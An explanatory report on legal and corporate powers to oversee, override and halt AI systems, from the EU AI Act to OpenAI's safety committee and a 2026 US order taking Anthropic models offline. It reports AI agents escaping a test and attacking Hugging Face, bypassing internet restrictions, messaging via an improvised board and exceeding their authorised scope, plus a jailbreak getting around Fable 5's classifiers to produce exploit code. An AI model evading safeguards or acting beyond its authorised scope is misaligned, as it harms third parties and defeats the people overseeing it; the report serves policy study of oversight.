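Article 14 regulates the design of the system, so its duties fall on the developer. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do. They must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. They must also be able to intervene in two ways:

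- In any particular situation, they can decide not to use the system, or they can disregard, override or reverse its output.
- They can interrupt the system through a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

At the bank, the stop procedure would halt the scoring, though the Act does not specify for which customers or for how long. What counts as a safe state depends on the system. Stopping the credit model is safe if unscored applications go to staff, but not if the bank's software treats a missing score as a rejection.

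These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the developer may either build a measure into the system or describe one for the deployer to carry out. A stop procedure could therefore be a page in the manual that tells the bank's IT staff how to disconnect the model.

The strictest rule covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. A deployer may act on a match only after at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, although false matches can cause some of the worst harm in these areas.

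The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use.

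Article 26 makes an exception for banks, which meet their monitoring obligation by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. The exception mentions only monitoring, so a bank probably still has to suspend a dangerous model, but its ordinary risk procedures will largely determine how soon anyone notices the danger.

Article 26 gives a body outside the deployer the power to stop one use of AI. Police who run facial recognition on recorded footage to find a particular suspect generally need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop that use at once and delete the personal data linked to it.

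Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that under draft Commission guidelines, a system stays in the high-risk class if the employee placed between it and the final decision cannot in fact overturn its output. Adding such an employee would therefore not release the deployer from these duties.

None of these duties applies yet. The rules for systems such as credit models were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products that EU law already regulates. Until the duties apply, a bank does not breach either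 article if its loan officers cannot override its credit model.

### The overseer and her employer

Neither article gives the individual overseer a clear right against her employer. Article 14 requires the system to have a control she could use, but does not address whether her manager lets her use it. Article 26 requires the bank to give authority to whoever it appoints as overseer. It does not entitle any particular employee to be appointed, and it leaves the bank free to organise its own staff and resources.

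Suppose the bank appoints her, then disciplines her for overriding too many rejections. A regulator could well conclude that she never had the necessary authority, and that the bank therefore breached Article 26. But the article gives her no way to get her job back. She can complain to the regulator, and EU whistleblower law protects employees who report breaches of the Act, but it doesn't protect her for overriding the model. Any further protection would have to come from her contract or from national employment law.

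EU legislators went further for people who work through digital labour platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires platforms to appoint people to oversee the software that monitors workers and makes decisions about them. These overseers must have the authority they need, "including for overriding automated decisions" (quoted in National Law Review). They also have special protection from adverse treatment, according to Equinet (2024), the European network of equality bodies, and Linklaters' *Platform Work Directive* confirms that this covers dismissal. If an overseer is sacked for rejecting the software's recommendation to suspend a courier's account, she therefore has a claim against her employer.

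The directive also requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how automated decisions affect workers. If they find a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed workers' rights, they must take steps to prevent a repetition, which can include modifying the system or ceasing to use it. Workers can also ask for a review of a decision. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, offer compensation.

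An EU directive takes effect mainly through national law, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws. In a country that misses the deadline, an overseer generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. Even where the law is in place, she may struggle to prove why a platform did not renew her temporary contract.

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires US federal agencies to stop using any "high-impact" AI system that does not meet minimum practices. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before use, monitoring, operator training and human oversight. Agencies had a year to document that they were following them.

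A missing safeguard is therefore enough to require a stop, without proof that the system harmed anyone. But the agency that wants to use the system also judges whether the system complies. Its chief AI officer can waive a required practice in writing if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. An agency could therefore meet the April 2026 deadline without shutting down any system.

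| | EU AI Act | Platform Work Directive | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the duty** | Developer (Article 14), deployer (Article 26) | Digital labour platform | Federal agency |
| **When use must stop** | The deployer has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or rights | The platform finds discrimination risks or infringed rights, and stopping is the appropriate remedy | The system fails a minimum practice and has no waiver |
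| **Protection for an overseer who overrides** | None specific | Protection from dismissal and other adverse treatment | None specific |
| **Key date** | December 2027 or August 2028 | National law due by 2 December 2026 | April 2026 |

### Whether people use the power

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded from existing research that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. The policies can also help agencies adopt faulty systems, because having an overseer makes a system look safer than it is. Green wanted agencies to show, before adopting a system, that their planned oversight works.

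Medical experiments in which researchers know the correct answer support his doubts about overseers. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a review by the EU institutions' data protection authority, describes two. In one, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. In the other, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. Their accuracy fell significantly when they saw a wrong recommendation with a simple, clear explanation, so explanations do not always help an overseer spot mistakes.

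Bauer cites a randomised trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The AI could still have reduced the total number of errors, because this percentage covers only the errors made with its assistance.

The doctors in these experiments were free to reject the AI's answer, so a lack of authority cannot explain why they followed it. But no patient's health depended on their answers, and they might have examined a real scan more carefully.

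Override rates from everyday use are harder to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. Officers might be approving the recommendations without checking them, or the tool might usually be right.

People can learn little from an override rate unless they also know which outputs were wrong. Suppose the credit model scores 2,000 applications and gets 100 of them wrong, and loan officers override 100 scores, following the model 95% of the time. If they override exactly the 100 wrong scores, no errors remain. But if they override at random, they correct about 5 errors and turn about 95 correct decisions into wrong ones, which leaves the bank with about 190 wrong decisions instead of 100.

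Airport security software tests screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments, then telling the screener whether she caught them. A bank could test its loan officers the same way, using invented applications whose scores it knows to be wrong. This would measure only how well they notice the errors the bank had thought of.

The EDPS also describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether overseers correct discrimination. In it, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with an AI system's recommendations and others without. One version of the system was designed to reduce bias and another was not. Participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests above fairness, even when the company had only implied those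 interests.

The EDPS reports the direction of these results but not their size, so it is unclear how much discrimination the overseers let through. The results do suggest that the bank's choice of model matters more than its loan officers' right to override it.

It might help if overseers recorded their own judgement before seeing the system's, or if two people assessed the same case without knowing each other's answer. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches requires both people to check separately, but it does not stop them from seeing the system's match first.

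### Who takes the blame

The bank's loan officer could have full authority to override the model but only thirty seconds per file, no figures on how it treats similar applicants, and a manager who queries every override. If a newspaper then uncovered the discrimination, the bank could point out that she had signed off on each rejection. Critics of human oversight argue that authority without time, information or protection shifts blame to the overseer without making anyone safer. The American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

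This argument combines two claims. The first, that overseers in this position will rarely use their authority, has fairly strong evidence behind it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could formally override the result, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

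Lack of time alone can keep an overseer from using an override power effectively. In the grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants had only about 15 seconds per answer. At that speed, an overseer can catch a blank page that was given full marks, but probably not a subtle misreading of a student's argument.

The evidence is mixed on the other claim, that the overseer ends up with the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. The NTSB criticised both the driver and Uber, whose system did too little to make sure she was watching the road. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, though it was also at fault. The driver, who had neglected her job, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and was sentenced to probation.

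From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices when the two did not match. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without a proper check because their targets rewarded volume. A royal commission later directed its harshest criticism at ministers and senior officials, not at those staff. It had the power to examine how the scheme was designed and who had approved it, whereas an inquiry into a single bad decision may examine only the last person who handled the file.

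Article 26 should make it harder for a bank to blame its loan officer, because the bank breached its own duty if it appointed her without the necessary authority or support. The article also lists competence and training, but not time. To fault the bank for giving her too little time, a regulator would have to treat time as a form of support. That seems reasonable, though the bank might dispute how much time a file needs.

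Job protection would solve only part of the problem. It would have helped Polish advisers who wanted to override the algorithm but feared their managers. It would have done little for the radiologists, who followed wrong suggestions even though they had no reason to fear punishment, and it wouldn't change much for a lender who sincerely puts the bank's profits first.

Individual overseers should arguably also keep some responsibility, because someone who faces no consequences for approving an obvious error has less reason to look for one. Even a hurried loan officer may override a refusal that was based on a glaring mistake in the applicant's file. The argument about blame is therefore a reason to improve her working conditions and to hold her employer responsible for them, but a weak reason to take away her power to override.

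### A model of penalties for oversight failures

Holding a company responsible is difficult when outsiders cannot tell whether its oversight is real. Suppose a bank pays an outside firm to assess loan applications with AI and have the firm's staff check the results. The bank can confirm that the firm appointed and trained reviewers, but it cannot easily tell whether they still look closely after a year in which the AI was nearly always right.

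Bauer models a contractual solution, in which the firm promises to pay a penalty if its work fails. A firm with alert reviewers can afford this promise more easily than one whose reviewers approve everything, so the promise tells the bank which kind of firm it is dealing with. For this to work, the penalty L must meet three conditions:

- L ≥ v/q, where v is the value of the work and q is the chance that the client can prove a failure. If failures are hard to prove, the penalty must be larger to compensate the client on average.
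- L must not exceed the capital that the firm can draw on, including its insurance.
- L ≤ mv, where m is the largest multiple of the actual loss that a court will enforce.

Failures are harder to prove if the client's checking tools share the blind spots of the AI they are checking, for instance because both rely on the same model. Suppose the work is worth €100,000 and the client could normally prove 85% of failures. If shared blind spots hide 30% of those, the share it can prove, q, falls to 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.595, and the penalty must be at least about €168,000. If a court limits the penalty to the actual loss of €100,000, the promise no longer distinguishes good firms from bad ones.

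English courts can enforce more than the actual loss. In a 2015 case, *Cavendish v Makdessi*, the UK Supreme Court held that a contractual penalty is valid unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer assumes that keeping human oversight effective could count as such an interest, but only if penalties of the size that businesses expect courts to enforce would actually distinguish good firms from bad ones. This makes the law partly self-fulfilling, because courts enforce large penalties only where businesses already expect them to. He expresses this as

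m′ = 1 + λF(m)

where m is the multiple that businesses currently expect courts to enforce and m′ is the one they expect next. F(m) is the share of cases in which m is large enough for the promise to work, and λ is the most that courts will add to the actual loss, as a multiple of it.

With λ set at 3 for England, expectations settle at one of two levels. If businesses initially expect a multiple above 1.77, it rises to 4; if they expect less, it falls to 1 and the promise stops working. A shortage of insurance can push the market from the higher level to the lower one. In one simulation, firms could cover only 1.5 times the value of the work. After three periods of this, the multiple was heading for 1, and the return of insurance did not reverse the fall. A one-period shortage did no lasting damage. For the United States and Austria, where the law allows less above actual loss, the model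 gives only the lower outcome.

Bauer chose these values from legal sources rather than estimating them from market data. He knows of no court that has recognised effective human oversight as a legitimate interest of this kind. He discloses that he runs a firm that sells compliance advice. The simpler part of the model is more persuasive than the predictions about courts because it needs fewer assumptions. If clients can prove only some failures, a penalty equal to the actual loss is too small. The inequality for advisory oversight likewise implies that a sanction must be larger when it is less likely to be imposed.

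The penalties in this model are payments between businesses, so it does not cover regulators' fines or the punishment of individual overseers. It also assumes that a firm either maintains effective human oversight or abandons it. It therefore leaves out a firm that keeps its reviewers but gives them fifteen seconds per file and dismisses whoever missed the error that triggered the penalty.

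## Powers to stop a release inside the company

A loan officer can stop a credit model from deciding one application, but the developer's management decides whether to train and release the model. At frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, some people have the job of telling management to wait. Whether management must comply depends on who could enforce that instruction. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the best documented case because two state governments made it put its arrangements in writing.

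### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, each set conditions before agreeing not to object to the change.

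The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) allows the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, to require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. It also requires the nonprofit and the company to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power to halt releases. Both states also require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security.

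Under a power to halt, a release goes ahead unless the committee objects, while a right of approval makes the company wait for the committee's consent. OpenAI has not published the contract that would show which rule applies. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, says OpenAI has not explained what it counts as a safety and security matter.

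The conditions cover releases more clearly than training. A judge might decide that "mitigation measures" include stopping a training run, but halting a release is the only stop that either state mentions. A model can do harm before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A veto over releases probably would not have prevented the attack.

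### Enforcing the committee's decision

If management released a model over the committee's objection, several parties could respond:

- The nonprofit's board could enforce the contract or remove the company's directors. But in September 2026 every member of that board except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, so they would be voting on their own removal. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who served only the nonprofit, and had not yet done so.
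- California's attorney general could go to the San Francisco Superior Court, which the agreement names for disputes. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent.
- Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. She could presumably sue too, though her office's announcement names neither a court nor a penalty.

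Employees and members of the public are not parties to the California agreement, so they would have to persuade an official to act.

The California agreement also leaves room to weaken the committee. It states that the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases, but the next sentence requires only advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. If OpenAI abolished the power, the attorney general could argue that this violated the first sentence, and OpenAI could answer that the second allows changes.

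On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which is for breach of the 2025 agreement. The state may have chosen general law because it covers unsafe testing more clearly than the agreement, which is about releases. California is seeking court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and no court has ruled yet.

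### The committee's record

In May 2026 Kolter testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He reported no pushback. So the committee does more than receive reports, but outsiders don't know which models it delayed or why, and the testimony does not show what would happen if management refused a request for delay.

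The committee may also lack epistemic access, Sterz and colleagues' term for knowing enough to recognise a risk. Its chair can attend the company's board meetings and must receive the same safety information as the company's directors. But the members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone on the nonprofit's staff helps them oversee the company. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation that later led to the Hugging Face attack, but advised that stopping it "was not required". It is unclear whether anyone told the committee.

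Most decisions never reach a board committee. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on when a model is safe enough, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework also calls for development to stop if a model reaches a "critical" level of capability, for example in hacking. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower document to comply with Californian and EU rules. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI faces penalties under California law if it violates the second document, which leaves out the commitment to stop development.

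### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to make a broader promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

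One reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful developer pauses alone, a less careful one may take the lead and may release the same dangerous model. Another is that a company that would abandon its pledge under pressure is more honest if it admits this in advance. But developers are most tempted to skip safeguards when competition is close, which is also when the new policy no longer requires a pause. Anthropic could also delete the pledge because it wrote it, while OpenAI would at least have to warn California before weakening its committee.

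The new policy relies heavily on published risk reports. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed what Anthropic's February report said about AI systems automating AI research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey whose sample size and framing made it weak evidence. METR could publish this criticism but had no power to make Anthropic hold back a model.

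Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a stronger check, with government powers to "block or deter" the release of models that carry a serious risk of catastrophe, though it also warns against overly broad powers. This position is consistent with dropping the pledge, because a law would bind Anthropic's rivals too.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped some of their work in 2026, apparently without an order from any regulator. Several of these stops involved reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

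| Company and date | What stopped | Reason or trigger | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities | Yes, it lasted two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Yes, on 28 August |
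| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Outside hacking evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Claude models had broken into three organisations during faulty evaluations | The training pause lasted several weeks; unclear for the evaluations |
| OpenAI, by 25 September | Other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | An agent had got around internet restrictions | Unclear |
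| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Unclear |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) covers its August pauses, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes its own. News reports differ on what prompted OpenAI's September pause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributed it to an agent that contacted an outside chatbot during a training run on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, but gave no date. The Wall Street Journal reported the shelved release, and Reuters relayed that report in *OpenAI shelves new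 AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These pauses could show that companies act without being forced to. OpenAI gave up training time and a product launch while its rivals kept competing. The shelved release is the best evidence for this view, because OpenAI's own tests found the fault before the public had access to the model. The delays Kolter described also support it.

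The August pauses could equally show that companies act only after an incident, and on their own terms. An OpenAI team had noticed agents communicating through an improvised message board as early as May, but did not understand what it meant. The pauses came only after Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police. OpenAI then restarted its largest training run. According to Not For Private Gain, the company had not yet updated its framework to say what safeguards a model with critical abilities needs.

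The companies were also under outside pressure. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The later stops are therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if no regulator were watching.

The sceptical reading fits the August pause better than the shelved release. In the compliance condition, a company expects to lose much more from ignoring a warning (r) just after a public scandal, and a two-week pause keeps the cost of correction (c) low. Neither company has shown that it would stop for six months over a risk that nobody outside the company knew about. A binding order could also let a regulator decide when work may resume, which the companies decided for themselves in 2026.

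### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need approval to publish.

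OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, and their terms are tighter:

- METR will look for behaviour that OpenAI did not intend in its largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledged that this is less than METR had proposed.
- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers. It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
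- Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. It cannot publish results about models used only inside the company.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI says these terms balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and the assessors can see material such as source code and training data. Critics consider the terms too restrictive. OpenAI often approves the assessment team's members and chooses which staff they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise. He pointed out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own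 safety commitments.

None of the reported terms at either company lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release. Evaluators only advise, and they apply pressure mainly by publishing. Giving them a veto might make the companies more selective about whom they let in. But publication works slowly if an assessment takes months and a release takes a day, and an evaluator that needs the company's approval to publish has little leverage.

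On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it, but it has had some influence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI cited its commitments under the accord when it announced the four assessors.

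A voluntary promise can also have legal consequences if a company misleads the public about keeping it. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But companies might respond to the risk of such claims by promising less.

### Who chooses the auditor

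An evaluator that criticises a developer too harshly may not get access to the next model. METR employee Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", CalMatters reported. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but this removes only part of the pressure, because companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to models and free usage, as METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges.

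Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its work as an embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter described in the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

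Staff who talk to evaluators may feel pressure too. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Either way, employees who saw colleagues dismissed may tell evaluators less.

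A panel advising California's governor, Gavin Newsom, suggested in November that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. The panel also wanted the state to license auditors and to revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise. A state-assigned auditor would have less reason to please the developer, because the developer could not replace it.

Evidence from pollution auditing supports the idea. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that compared factories that chose and paid their own auditors with factories whose auditors were randomly assigned and paid from a central fund. The assigned auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. But inspectors also rechecked some of the assigned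 auditors' readings, so assignment alone may not explain the improvement.

Assigning auditors would be harder for frontier AI. Few organisations can do this work, and a state official might choose one that doesn't understand the model. Auditors also need more cooperation to search millions of records from a training run than to measure smoke from a chimney. A company could meet its formal duties to an auditor it didn't want without volunteering any information.

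The state would also have to require companies to accept the auditor it assigned. Two laws Newsom signed in 2026 provide for registering auditors and setting standards for them, but companies do not have to use one, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

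## Shutdown powers governments already have

An auditor, even one assigned by a state, can only report what it finds. The US government went much further in June 2026, when it used an export control law to force Anthropic to take its two newest models offline worldwide. The European Union has powers designed for AI but has apparently not yet used them to remove a model. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models that mostly require developers to disclose information.

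### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

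Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reports that on Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the problem during a White House call about something else, and officials urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary.

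The two sides describe Friday differently. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. In both accounts, the government first asked for a withdrawal and Anthropic did not comply.

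Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Lutnick required the company to obtain a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m. that evening.

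The letter meant that by Friday evening Anthropic needed the government's consent before supplying the models to foreign users, which it had been free to do that morning unless the government stopped it.

The order worked this fast because users reached the models through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners could cut off, and because Anthropic obeyed. Neither would have helped much if the company had published the weights.

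### The reason for the order

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. The reports can both be right, because Lutnick named the kind of danger that the export regulations cover but did not set out the facts that made it likely. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

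Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. If Anthropic is right, the jailbreak gave Chinese intelligence nothing that it could not already get from a Chinese model.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

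Officials took the danger more seriously. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Another official told Axios that no other model then surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. He told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reported. He did not describe the analysis in detail, so outsiders cannot compare it with Anthropic's.

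The best argument for acting on weak evidence is that a minor jailbreak may lead to a serious one. Anthropic itself considered Fable 5 too dangerous to release without safeguards. If the government had waited for proof that someone could get past all of them, that proof might have come from an attack. But this argument would justify an order against almost any powerful model, because every developer's safeguards have some weaknesses. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases.

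Anthropic said that US officials took part in weeks of testing of Fable 5's safeguards before the release. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times, and that the government had not objected.

### Who lost access

The order barred access only by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

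The same thing could happen with a much smaller order. Suppose a regulator tells the bank to stop using its credit model on applicants who have taken a career break. If the application form does not ask about career breaks, the bank can obey only by switching the model off for all applicants. A regulator that wants a narrow shutdown must first find out which users or functions the company can separate.

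Officials may have intended the export letter's wide effect. If the Anthropic source's account is accurate, they had asked for a complete takedown at 1 p.m., and the letter had the same effect. It also applied to Mythos 5, although the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5. Mythos 5 had only a small number of known customers, so a list of permitted organisations might have worked for it from the start.

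Some of the people who lost access were on the side the government wanted to protect. Mythos 5's users were trying to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. Rozenshtein pointed out that controls on foreign staff could also shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

Customers had no warning and no part in the negotiations. The Next Web (2026) reported that one customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Legion used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada.

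### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, and talks continued almost daily. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but the government eventually accepted weaker ones. Many security experts think safeguards that nobody can bypass are impossible with current models.

In a second letter, dated 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic said the organisations were American and that they operate and defend critical infrastructure.

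Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. In his letter he cited three commitments by Anthropic:

- to look for security risks proactively and deal with them
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases
- to tell the government about malicious activity

Anthropic's main technical change was a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The company admits that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were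 already that strong, the 18 days led to a fairly small improvement.

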